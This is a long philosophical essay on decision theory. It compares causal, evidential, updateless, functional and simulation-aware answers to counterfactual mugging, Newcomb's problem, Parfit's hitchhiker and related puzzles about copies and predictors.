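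Free information does not normally make a careful decision-maker worse off. The exceptions are cases where someone else responds to what she knows or to what she would do with it. A kidnapped man may sensibly keep his eyes shut so that his captor has less reason to kill him, and Ana's wish for a blindfold is sensible in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares count such behaviour against CDT and EDT, but they grant that it would be reasonable to bind or blind oneself if that were important for getting more utility. Their deeper objection is that an agent following FDT would get the money without doing either. This returns to the dispute over whether average success is the right test.

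Wanting one thing before looking and another afterwards would be incoherent if a single person wanted both at once. A selfish copy at the empty box doesn't want both. The $10,000 would go to someone else, and if Christiano is right that looking has changed what she wants, she and the real copy are like two people with opposed interests. Her choice is unfortunate for Ana as she was before looking, but it isn't inconsistent. Beauty is a harder case, because all the money goes to her, and she wants as much of it as possible on every day of the week. She also learns nothing on waking that she didn't expect on Sunday. If she accepts the second bet, a conflict of interests can't explain her loss.

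Under one version of CDT, a plan can be rational to choose but not rational to carry out. Schwarz gives an example in *More on Dynamic Consistency in CDT* (2021). In it, a transparent box is empty, and an opaque box holds $100 if a predictor forecast one-boxing. A person may take one box, take both, or let a coin decide. The predictor always foresees which of these three options she chooses, but not how the coin lands. She must then bet on whether it correctly forecast how many boxes she took. She wins $25 or loses $75 if she bets that it did, and wins $75 or loses $25 if she bets that it did not.

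If she makes the two choices separately, she takes one box, bets that the forecast was right, and gets $125. If she has to settle on a whole plan at the start, she cannot settle on that one. Intending to one-box would make her confident that the $100 was there, and then taking both boxes and betting against the predictor would look better, at $175. She can only settle on tossing the coin and betting against the predictor, which yields $75 on average. The power to bind herself would therefore leave her worse off. Schwarz explains that the predictor gives worse options to people who have that power. The example helps followers of EDT less, because they would choose the $125 plan from the start. Schwarz also considers only cases where no relevant information about the world arrives between the choices, whereas Ana's copies look into a box.

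MacAskill would judge acts and dispositions separately, like the causal theorists who approve of a disposition to one-box but not of the act. *Reframing LessWrong-style Decision Theory as "Commitment Theory"* (2026) builds on a similar distinction. It advises everyone to resolve now to do whatever it would have been good to bind oneself to do. Someone who has made this resolution takes the left box and burns, while still thinking the act irrational.

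*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes someone who never made such a resolution. Facing the transparent boxes, she realises that she would have liked to bind herself, and decides to act as if she had. DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to do this. He compares her position to Nesov's coin toss, where one can hold that a person should commit to paying if she has the chance beforehand, but should keep the money if she meets the problem only after losing the toss.

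## The view that every copy should follow the plan made in advance

On the opposite view, a copy should follow the best plan made before observation, even if she has nothing to gain from it now. Ana's copy at the empty box would leave the small box, and the real copy would get $10,000. Most of the argument about this view concerns Nesov's coin toss, in which a real person loses money by following the plan.

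### Counterfactual mugging

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a predictor that never lies tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks Ana for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. Ana first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails. The predictor will never come back, and nothing else depends on what she does.

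| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuses | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is the better policy, since its expected gain is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once Ana has seen tails, paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing. If she is sure that she is the real Ana, she keeps her money under both CDT and EDT, but she still pays under updateless choice.

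Ana pays only if the coin lands tails and gets the prize only if it lands heads, so the Ana who pays never collects. Nesov stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly every parallel world, to discourage readers from assuming that another Ana is collecting the money in one of them.

If the coin lands heads, the predictor has to find out what Ana would have done after tails. It can do this by running a simulated copy of her who sees tails and is asked for $100. If the copy pays, the real Ana gets $10,000. If the coin lands tails, the predictor can ask the real Ana. The case for updateless choice does not rely on Ana being unsure whether she is real or simulated.

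*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that it treats as equivalent to Nesov's, although nobody in it offers a strange bargain. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows how she thinks, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents every time. So to keep a high card secret, Alice has to hide her low cards too, which loses her 25 cents each time she draws one.

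### The argument from reflective consistency

Suppose that Ana follows CDT or EDT, and that on the day before the toss someone offers to turn her into a person who pays. The predictor has not examined her yet, so if she accepts, it will predict that she pays, and her expected winnings will rise from nothing to $4,950. She should accept even if the change costs $4,000. So by her own theory's standards, she should stop following it before she meets the predictor. A follower of updateless choice has no such reason to change, because she would already pay. The argument's conclusion is that a theory cannot be the right account of rational choice if its own followers should replace it.

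Yudkowsky and Soares argue in this way against CDT. They grant that a theory might deserve credit for exposing its own flaws, but they call a way of deciding "rational" only if the best theory endorses it. A commenter on Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* adds that an agent able to rewrite itself would not keep an inconsistent theory for long, and considers studying such theories a waste of time.

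The argument shows what Ana should do on the day before the toss, but in Nesov's story she hears of the game only after the toss. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a follower of CDT would stop using it for future problems but keep using it in any problem already under way. They mention that two causal theorists, Burgess and Joyce, accept this change of standard over time as rational.

Even if it is rational to bind oneself to pay, showing that someone who has not done so should also pay requires a further premise. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* says more bluntly that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y had better do X when Y occurs. Another reader replies that the coin has already landed, so Ana no longer has an even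 chance of the prize.

The premise is more persuasive in the standard Newcomb problem, where someone who acts as though she had bound herself will probably find a million dollars in the box. After tails, Ana can learn what sort of person she is, but she cannot win any money. She could also resolve to pay in every future game but refuse in the current one. That would give her the benefit of the policy from then on, and the argument from consistency does not count against it. Someone who thinks she should also pay this time has to defend the further premise directly.

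### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Philosophers have also proposed theories that don't require an actual commitment. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) responds to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who had argued that a theory is not at fault if it brings disaster only to people who cannot bind themselves. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. If she eats infinitely many, God expels her from Eden. Eating each piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so she eats them all. If she could bind herself to stop after some finite number, she could eat most of the apple and stay in Eden. Meacham objects that an Eve who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem, which means her success does not excuse a theory that leads the other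 Eve to disaster.

Under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, an agent does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do, whether or not she ever had the chance. She first compares comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem she could face. The value of a strategy S is the sum, over all possible worlds w, of ic(w : S) × u(w), where ic(w : S) is the probability she initially gave to w on the supposition that she follows S, and u(w) is how much she initially valued w. She then does what the best strategy assigns to her present problem. If Ana initially gave heads a probability of 50%, a strategy of paying is worth $4,950 more than one of refusing, so she pays.

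Critics asked Meacham why anyone should act on initial beliefs instead of current ones. Meacham replies that critics who define a reasonable act as the one with the highest expected utility on current beliefs have assumed the answer. If they leave the definition open, the theory should be judged by whether its recommendations are intuitively right. That test does not clearly favour the theory. An agent who acts on initial beliefs in the bomb case takes the left box and burns. Meacham also mentions an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to drink if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going, although she will probably drink once she is there.

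A second version of the theory uses the agent's present values and her present estimate of her initial beliefs. Under both versions, Ana should pay if she simply wants money and always has. But suppose that seeing tails makes her stop caring about what would have happened after heads. Paying is still worth $4,950 by her initial values, but by her present values it is worth 0.5 × −$100 = −$50, because the prize no longer counts, so under the second version she refuses.

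The difference matters for Christiano's copies because he holds that looking into a box changes what a copy wants. If he is right, the second version no longer supports the original plan. The argument from consistency is also weaker. Meacham does not expect a good theory to recommend itself to people whose values are about to change. Someone who now cares about happiness but will soon care only about money has reason to restrict her future choices, whatever theory she follows.

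### Functional decision theory

A follower of functional decision theory also pays, but for a different reason. *Functional Decision Theory* compares a person and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both add the same numbers, they show the same answer, although neither affects the other. Ana's way of deciding is likewise a function from what she sees to what she does. If the predictor simulates her seeing tails, the simulation runs the same function on the same input, so it makes the same choice.

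When Ana sees tails, she therefore compares what would happen if this function returned "pay" with what would happen if it returned "refuse". If it returns "pay", she loses $100 after tails, but the simulated copy also pays, so she gains $10,000 after heads. She still gives heads its original weight, because under this theory an observation determines which output she is choosing and does not remove any possibilities from the sum. Paying is again better by $4,950 on average.

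*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* separates two ways in which this reasoning departs from the usual theories. Ana chooses a rule instead of a single act, and she stops conditioning on what she has seen. Choosing a rule would not by itself lead her to pay. If she asked which rule is best given that the coin landed tails, she would still refuse, because paying would lose her $100 and refusing would lose her nothing.

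To apply the theory, she must know which things in the world depend on her function. If the predictor runs an exact simulation, the simulated choice clearly depends on it. If the predictor relies on rough notes about her character, the dependence is harder to establish. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out such dependence from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They also admit that they have no satisfactory account of what it means to suppose that a fixed function gives a different output, which is like supposing that a sum has a different answer. They regard this as a technical difficulty, since mathematicians can reason about conjectures that may turn out to be false.

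### Testing theories by their results

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) defends this family of theories by comparing a decision theorist to a pharmacist. To test a drug, the pharmacist varies the treatment, controls for everything else and sees who recovers. A decision theorist can run a similar trial in thought, but has to choose whether to vary what people do or which theory they follow. With transparent boxes, a trial of acts favours taking both, because that always adds $1,000. In a trial of theories, the predictor responds to the theory each person follows, so people whose theory recommends taking one box usually leave with $1 million.

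Greene prefers to test theories by how well their followers do, on the grounds that rationality should not hold people back. If people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the most rational should do best. Greene's test is fair only if everyone has accurate beliefs and unlimited power to calculate, and nobody rewards or punishes people for the theory itself. We learn nothing about CDT if a demon kills its followers, just as we learn nothing about a drug if someone poisons the patients who take it. Newcomb's predictor is allowed because it responds only to the choice it expects.

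In Nesov's game, the result depends on when the trial starts. If it starts before the toss, payers average $4,950 and refusers get nothing. If it includes only people who have already seen tails, payers end up $100 poorer. Greene starts a trial when someone could first adopt a theory, to capture all the theory's effects. This makes sense if we want to compare theories. But someone who agrees with Schwarz that we should judge a choice in the situation at hand has no reason to start there.

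Greene also criticizes the earlier theories. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" keeps to resolutions she has actually made, so she does no better than a follower of CDT when nobody warns her of the game. Meacham's theory avoids that problem but has another. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its forecast at noon on 1 July 2017, and Ana reads Meacham's formula causally, one-boxing is the better strategy only if she thinks it might still be before then. With the standard prizes and a nearly perfect predictor, she must give this a probability of at least 0.1%. But she has to set that probability as if she had no evidence about anything, including the date, and Greene doubts that it has a definite value.

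Greene's approach does not cover every predictor. If the forecast came before Ana was born, her decision theory cannot have affected it, and Greene says a trial would then test whatever produces agents, not how they decide. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) calculates what an agent would expect to get if her decision theory were set to each candidate in turn. It does this for forecasts that depend on the theory to different degrees. With the standard prizes, one-boxing theories do better when the theory fully determines the forecast, and two-boxing theories do $1,000 better when it has no effect.

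### Gains that reach the chooser and gains that do not

Many people who would refuse to pay after tails would keep to a plan in Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift into town in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory*, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in town, a hitchhiker who follows CDT or EDT gains nothing by paying, so she cannot honestly promise to pay and the driver usually leaves her behind. If the driver is equally good at judging payers and refusers, a payer loses $10,990 on average and a refuser loses $990,000.

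Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this problem has the same structure as the transparent boxes problem when the predictor tests only what the agent does on seeing a full box. They suspect that people would pay the driver but take both boxes because of how the stories are told, one with a rescuer and a debt and the other with money in plain view. They conclude that we should not put much trust in intuitions about either problem.

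The hitchhiker who pays has had her life saved, but Ana gets nothing for her $100. Demski drew a similar distinction in *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018). In "all-upside" cases, the person who follows the plan gains from it. In "mixed-upside" cases, such as Nesov's, the gain goes to other possible selves, who the chooser no longer believes exist.

Demski's example of an all-upside case is a Newcomb problem in which the person has more computing power than the predictor and can work out its forecast before choosing. If she works it out and treats it as settled, she takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the opaque box empty. If she instead takes only the opaque box whatever she calculates, the predictor can foresee that too, and she gets the million.

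A reader replied that the gains go to a different possible self in both types of case. The reader thought the cases differ in whether the chooser can make her own situation impossible by acting differently. Someone who would refuse to pay a driver who predicts perfectly would never have reached the town, but Ana can see tails whatever she would do about it. Another comment was that, for someone making a commitment, an all-upside plan is certain to improve matters, while a mixed-upside plan is a gamble.

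Christiano's boxes have features of both types. With a perfect predictor, leave/leave guarantees the real copy $10,000 and no real copy gives anything up, so committing to it in advance has no downside. But a selfish copy at the empty box has no more to gain from following the plan than Ana has after tails. The plan is easier to defend in Christiano's case because it doesn't make a real person poorer, but that doesn't give the selfish copy a reason to follow it.

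### Odds that the chooser no longer believes

The figure of $4,950 depends on giving heads a probability of one half, and *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where that probability comes from. One half was Ana's prior probability, but she has since seen tails and now gives heads a probability of zero. Demski also notes in *Two Types of Updatelessness* that the claim that paying has a higher expected value depends entirely on the prior.

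In Nesov's game the exact prior probability of heads makes little difference, since paying is the better policy if it is above about 1%, but in other cases the exact prior determines what the agent should do. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can cause $1,000,000 of damage and demands $1,000 to prevent it, but threatens only people she expects to pay. If she wrongly picks a refuser 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so an agent that follows their theory refuses. It refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, when it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost it $1,000,000. If its prior had put the error rate above 0.1%, it would have paid. Two agents that follow the theory could therefore agree on every fact about the letter and still have to act differently because of what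 they once believed.

A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay in Nesov's game. If p is the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Nesov's predictor, a policy of paying has an expected value of (1 − p) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Other readers objected that No-mega is irrelevant once Nesov's predictor has appeared. But an updateless agent cannot dismiss No-mega for that reason, any more than she can dismiss heads after seeing tails. She can dismiss it only if she thought it unlikely from the start.

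Defenders can reply that an updateless agent still learns from evidence, as in Dai's urn example, so in ordinary decisions she can correct for a poor prior. But when the outcome in one possibility depends on what she does in another, she keeps the weights she gave them at the start, even if later evidence suggests they were mistaken. *Embedded Agency* adds that the theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. A real person meets situations she never thought of, so she has no advance plan for them.

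This objection applies less to Christiano's case, because leave/leave does not depend on a coin. The real copy does best under leave/leave as long as the predictor works as described.

### When the coin is a mathematical fact

Suppose the predictor replaces the coin toss with a mathematical fact, such as whether some very large number is prime. Ana can't tell at first, so she gives both answers some probability, and a policy of paying may look good. When she does the calculation, she learns that one of the answers was impossible all along. To follow the policy, she has to reason as if she didn't know this.

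It is hard to say how much mathematics Ana should ignore. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski says that an agent should ignore enough to pay, but not so much that she no longer understands the game and acts at random. There seems to be no natural cutoff. If the number ends in 4, for example, Ana sees at once that it isn't prime. There are many other quick tests for prime numbers, and the theory doesn't determine which of them, including this one, she may use before she settles on a policy.

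One participant imagined a predictor that asks for $1 and says that it would have paid $100 if the second prime number had been 4. The participant first suggested that Ana should treat as unknown whatever the predictor didn't know when it chose the question. The reply was that she has no reason to adopt the predictor's ignorance, since the point of updateless choice is to follow a plan that is good by her own prior. Some of these bargains are bad, and it also matters how the predictor picks its questions. If it searches for complicated statements that it knows to be false and promises money if they are true, Ana should never pay. If its method is as likely to pick true statements as false ones, a policy of paying might do well on average, even when the statement turns out to be absurd.

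Another participant tried to make the problem precise with an agent that can search only through short proofs. The predictor can search through medium-length proofs, which are enough to work out what the agent will do, and settling the mathematical question takes a long proof. For each act, the agent looks for a short proof of what it would get under each answer, then picks the act with the highest total. It finds that paying yields −$100 under one answer and $10,000 under the other, a total of $9,900, and it finds no proof that refusing does better, so it pays.

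The participant pointed out that the agent pays only because it cannot work out what would happen if it refused, so this is less of a success than it looks. The agent has no short proof that the question is hard. For all the agent can prove, the predictor may be able to rule out the answer that would lead it to ask for money. The predictor's test would then be trivially satisfied, and the predictor would reward everyone, including agents who refuse.

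Demski suggested that an agent might instead guess that the question is hard, from experience or from the assumptions behind cryptography. The other participant then proposed that the agent think for a short fixed time, choose a policy using the probabilities it has reached, and follow that policy from then on. But if the agent stops too early, its probabilities may be so poor that it chooses a terrible policy, and if it thinks too long, it learns the answer and no longer sees a reason to pay. Demski thought that a good theory might have to be consistent without being fully updateless in mixed-upside cases. Failing that, one might have to give up reflective consistency and find another way to get the benefits people had hoped it would bring.

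## The view that a copy should allow that it may be the simulated one

An updateless agent takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem because that was the best plan before she observed anything. Scott Aaronson and the statistician Radford Neal recommend the same choice but let the person use everything she knows when she chooses. If the predictor makes its forecast by running a copy of her, she may be that copy. If she is, the predictor has not yet filled the real box, and her choice determines what goes in it.

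### How a choice could fill the box

Aaronson argues that an agent cannot find out whether she is the real copy or the simulated one. If she pinches herself to prove that she is real, the simulated copy does the same. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be either and wants the real copy to have as much money as possible.

| | She is real | She is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| What the real copy gains if she takes one box instead of two | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 |

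If she has a 50% chance of being simulated, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so even a follower of CDT takes one box. Any chance above one in 1,001 is enough. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that this advantage is the same whatever the other copy does. A follower of EDT also counts what her choice indicates about the other copy, so with a nearly perfect predictor she calculates an advantage of almost $999,000, about twice as much.

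This view does not require a choice to affect the past. Nozick's 1969 paper argued for two-boxing on the grounds that a friend who could see into both boxes would advise taking both. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, replies that the friend may not be there if the person choosing is simulated, and that a friend who is there and understands the situation would advise taking one box. Neal had written a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected, and Aaronson arrived at it independently in 2005.

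*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a later post by someone who had also thought of the argument independently, drew the objection that CDT rules out any influence on earlier choices. One participant in the discussion answered that the real and simulated copies are two people who make two decisions, and that the person choosing doesn't know which one she is, just as someone might know that she descends from a famous person but not whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild. CDT can handle ordinary uncertainty of this kind.

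The post extends the argument to Nesov's coin toss. Suppose the predictor simulates Ana only if the coin lands heads, and shows the simulated copy a coin that has landed tails. When Ana sees tails and the predictor asks for $100, she may be the real Ana after tails or the simulated Ana after heads. If these are equally likely, then with Nesov's prizes, paying is better by 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An updateless agent gets the same figure by giving heads its original weight, while Ana gets it because seeing tails doesn't prove that the real coin landed tails.

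The argument is weaker if the predictor doesn't run a copy. Neal thinks a predictor would need a detailed simulation to be right 99.99% of the time, but could sort people into categories and still be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices. Neal would take both boxes if the predictor only sorted people in this way. Neal also assumes that a detailed simulation of a person is conscious. If it were not, anyone who found herself thinking about the boxes would know that she was real. Cooper and colleagues suggest a less demanding condition, that perhaps a person should allow that she may be anything certain to act as she does, even if it is only a prediction in the predictor's mind.

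### Counting copies when the predictor sometimes guesses

Cooper and colleagues ask how far the argument extends beyond the standard problem. They consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time and simulates the person only if a coin lands tails. One-boxing is then the better policy beforehand by $499,000. A person facing the boxes could be in any of three positions, and her chance of being in each depends on how she counts copies.

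| | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| Real, after heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Real, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Simulated, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Advantage of one-boxing under CDT | $249,250 | $332,667 |

Halfing keeps the coin at even odds, while thirding favours tails because tails produces more copies. A causal reasoner takes one box under either method, but only because the million is so large. If the opaque box might hold just $2,500, one-boxing is still the better policy beforehand, with an expected payoff of $1,875 against $1,625 for taking both boxes. A causal reasoner who uses thirding still takes one box, because she calculates that doing so is better by about $167. If she uses halfing, one-boxing seems $125 worse, so she takes both boxes.

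Generalised Thirding extends the thirding rule to any number of positions. The probability of being in position s is

P(s) = E[#(s)] / Σ E[#(s′)],

where E[#(s)] is the number of times one would expect a copy to be in position s, given the agent's policy, and the sum runs over every position s′ in which a copy might have to choose. In the example, the expected number is one half for each of the three positions, so each has a probability of one third.

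This rule suits CDT because a causal reasoner counts only the effect of her own act. With the original prizes, the average number of copies is 1.5, and 1.5 × $332,667 is about $499,000, the full difference between the two policies. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) explains that a causal reasoner who uses halfing gives too little weight to outcomes that produce many copies. An evidential reasoner who uses thirding counts the other copies twice, as with Briggs's bets. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, therefore consider pairing CDT with Generalised Thirding and EDT with a rival rule, generalised double halving. Under double halving, a person keeps her original odds on the outcomes in which someone is in her situation, then divides each outcome's probability equally among the copies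 in it.

In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a result like Taylor's. If everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of her, the policy that is best before observation is always stable under CDT with Generalised Thirding, so she can accept it. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to predictors and other agents who are not exact copies.

A causal reasoner may also be able to accept much worse policies. Neal describes a predictor that runs three simulations and acts on what the majority do. If every copy takes one box with probability p, the real copy does best when p is about 0.99983, which earns her 8 cents more on average than always taking one box. A causal reasoner can accept this policy, but she can also accept always taking both boxes, which earns $1,000. Her choice affects the forecast only if she is simulated and the other two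 simulated copies disagree. If she expects every copy to take both boxes, her choice won't change the forecast, so she takes both too.

### When simulations can stand in for another mind

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the harder cases with identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank and must each stay silent or testify against the other. Dorothea gets 3 if both stay silent and 2 if both testify. If only she testifies, she gets 5, and if only Theodora testifies, Dorothea gets nothing. Theodora must choose twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and counts as silent only if she stays silent both times. If Dorothea stays silent with probability p, she expects Theodora to stay silent on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

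Dorothea can treat Theodora as a predictor. The formula gives the same probabilities as if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea on each occasion, then five times in six did what most of them did and otherwise did the opposite. In this model there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives herself a 6/7 chance of being simulated. In that case, three policies are acceptable under CDT, and I calculate their average payoffs as follows.

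| Dorothea's chance of staying silent | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best of all those open to her, and the middle one is the worst.

An exact model of this kind exists if the other party could produce its behaviour by simulating the agent's choice a fixed number of times and responding to the results. Each of the other party's probabilities must then be a polynomial in the agent's probabilities (here p and 1 − p) with no negative coefficients. Suppose Theodora instead stayed silent with probability 4p(1 − p). She would always stay silent if Dorothea tossed a fair coin, and never if Dorothea was certain to make a particular choice. No fixed number of simulations can reproduce this, because copies who toss coins will sometimes all make the same choice, and Theodora could not then tell them from copies who always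 make it.

If the dependence is continuous, simulations can still approximate it arbitrarily closely, and the best policies in the approximate problems approach the best policies in the real one. If the dependence is also differentiable, it is enough to model how the other party would respond to small changes in the policy the agent expects to follow. Cooper and colleagues also offer a version without simulations, called Generalised Generalised Thirding. For each party, it adjusts the weight and the effect of an act to match that party's response to small changes in the agent's policy.

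They apply it to a version of the example in which a drug makes Dorothea choose at random one time in five, and Theodora stays silent on each occasion with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). Dorothea's best policy is always to try to stay silent. With one permissible set of weights, she gives herself a 5/6 chance of being in Theodora's position, where staying silent gains her 0.6 on average, and a 1/6 chance of being in her own, where it costs her 2. Staying silent is better by 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so a follower of CDT stays silent.

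These results show that some set of beliefs would lead a follower of CDT to accept the best policy, but not that those beliefs are true. If Dorothea knows that Theodora is just a twin who thinks as she does, it is hard to see why she should give herself a 5/6 chance of being in Theodora's position. Cooper and colleagues guard against plain wishful thinking by not letting the payoffs affect the beliefs, but they choose the weights to fit the dependence. DiGiovanni's complaint about Beauty, that how a person chooses should not settle what she believes about her situation, applies here too.

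The method fails if the dependence can jump, for example if a predictor reacts sharply to the slightest chance that the agent will two-box. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some such problems an agent who follows CDT cannot accept the best policy under any reasonable self-locating beliefs. They call beliefs reasonable if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of her that might exist, thinks that her act makes that copy more likely to do the same, and gives no probability to positions that cannot occur. The method can also fail if the other parties' random choices are linked, for instance if Theodora's two choices tend to match for some reason other than her policy.

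### Copies who see different things

In the main model of Cooper and colleagues, the agent must choose the same way whatever she sees. They leave out observations partly because a person might otherwise consider only the copies who see what she sees. They imagine twins who face a prisoner's dilemma while wearing shoes of different colours. A twin who looks down knows which one she is, although the colour of her shoes doesn't affect how similarly the two think. If she rules out being the other twin, she may betray her twin under CDT, even though both would do better by staying silent.

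An appendix adds observations, so the agent can plan different choices for an empty box and a full one, as Ana does. A copy who sees an empty box asks whether a different choice there would be better, holding fixed what copies who see a full box do. For each observation, the weights depend on how the other parties respond to what the agent does on seeing it. Cooper and colleagues prove that the policy that is best before observation is still acceptable under CDT if the responses are smooth.

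If the copies are unselfish, leave/leave therefore passes the test in Christiano's example, but take/take still passes too. The appendix shows that the copies can keep to the best policy, but it does not show that they will reach it.

Both versions of the model also have only one payoff, which comes at the end and counts equally for every copy. Every simulated Dorothea in the model is trying to get the best outcome for the real Dorothea, whereas each twin wants the best outcome for herself.

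### The premise that the simulated copy cares

Aaronson made this assumption openly in a reply to a reader, saying that even if you are simulated, your goal is still to maximise the real copy's earnings. Aaronson returned to the argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), describing the two copies as "tethered together" with common interests. Neal supposes in a 2006 paper that the simulated copy has sympathy for the real one, or that the person had always meant to give the money to charity. In the charity case, the copies don't need to care about each other, because they both want the money to go to charity.

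If the simulated copy is selfish, the million is worth nothing to her, since the predictor will probably end the simulation soon after she chooses. The expected gain from one-boxing rather than two-boxing becomes 0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $1,000 = −$500, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes again. A selfish follower of EDT still takes one box. With a perfect predictor, she expects 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 from one-boxing and $500 from two-boxing, because if she is real, her choice is evidence of what the simulated copy did.

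In the standard problem, a follower of CDT who thinks she is equally likely to be simulated or real needs little concern for the other copy to take one box. She need only value the real copy's dollar at more than a tenth of a cent of her own. The prizes in Christiano's example are closer in size, so leave/leave is stable under CDT only if each copy values another's dollar at more than 10 cents of her own. A completely selfish copy at the empty box still takes the small box, even though she allows a 50% chance that she is simulated.

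Neal doubts that complete indifference to the real copy is coherent. A person changes from minute to minute, so if she cared only about "me" in so narrow a sense, she would not care about her own future self either, and every decision concerns the future. But a selfish person can reply that her future self will develop out of her present one and remember this moment, while the real copy will remember nothing from the simulation. So she can care about her own future without caring about the real copy, although she needs some account of which later people count as her.

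*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that the argument may fail because of the premise, but suggests that a designer would want to build an agent that cared about its real counterpart. That is good advice for the designer, but it doesn't give a copy that is already selfish any reason to care about its counterpart.

*Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a LessWrong post, describes a game in which the copies really are selfish. A woman must press "sim" or "not sim". If she presses "sim", a computer creates 1,000 copies of her, and each faces what looks like the same choice, but the copies' buttons create nobody. The original gets $10 for pressing "sim" and $9 for "not sim", while each copy gets $2 for "sim" and $1 for "not sim". Each of them wants money only for herself, and they all make the same choice.

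Pressing "sim" earns a player $1 more whether she is the original or a copy, so a follower of CDT presses it. A follower of EDT presses "not sim", because then there are no copies, so she must be the original and will get $9. If she pressed "sim", she would have a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the original, and would expect ($10 + 1,000 × $2) / 1,001, or about $2.01.

One participant compared the agent's choice to destroying the evidence for global warming, which would make people expect less of a catastrophe without making one less likely. The comparison seems right from the original's point of view, because only she can end up with the $9, and she would have had $10 by pressing "sim". Another participant answered that the choice bears on which person she has been all along, much as one-boxing bears on what is in the box.

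Before the game, the original would have wanted to press "sim", so here selfish evidential reasoners depart from the best plan and selfish causal reasoners follow it. In Newcomb's problem, the reverse is true. Selfish people who allow that they may be simulated therefore cannot rely on either theory to lead them to the best plan. If everyone in the game wanted to maximize the group's total money, they would press "sim" under both theories, and the group would get $2,010 instead of $9.

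Another participant in the discussion argued that anyone who expects to be copied should first change her aims. If she wants "money for me", her copies will compete, so she should decide to want money for the original, whether she turns out to be the original or the copy. Someone who had done this would satisfy Aaronson's premise. But someone pointed out in reply that if she turned out to be the copy, the change would have worked against her.

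### What is the simulation for?

Even a simulated copy who cares about the real one may not know how to help her. In the discussion of Christiano's example, one participant imagined a predictor that runs the same simulation but gives the real person the large prize only if the simulated copy takes the small box. A copy who left the small box to help the real person would then deprive her of $10,000.

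The same doubt applies to the standard problem. Let r be the probability, if she is simulated, that the predictor will follow the rules she has heard, and suppose that otherwise it will reward two-boxing with the million. At even odds of being simulated, the advantage of one-boxing is

0.5 × (2r − 1) × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000.

If r is 60%, one-boxing is better by $99,500. If r is 50%, the possible gains and losses in the simulation cancel out, so she takes both boxes for the $1,000. One-boxing is better for her only if r is above 50.05%. For Ana's copy at the empty box, who is sure she is simulated if everyone follows leave/leave, the threshold is 50%, assuming both kinds of predictor offer the same prize.

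This resembles the problem of No-mega, a being that rewards people who refuse to pay in Nesov's game. An updateless agent has to give No-mega the weight it had in her prior. A copy who acts on her present beliefs can also use any evidence she has gained since, but if she is simulated, the predictor may have chosen everything she sees.

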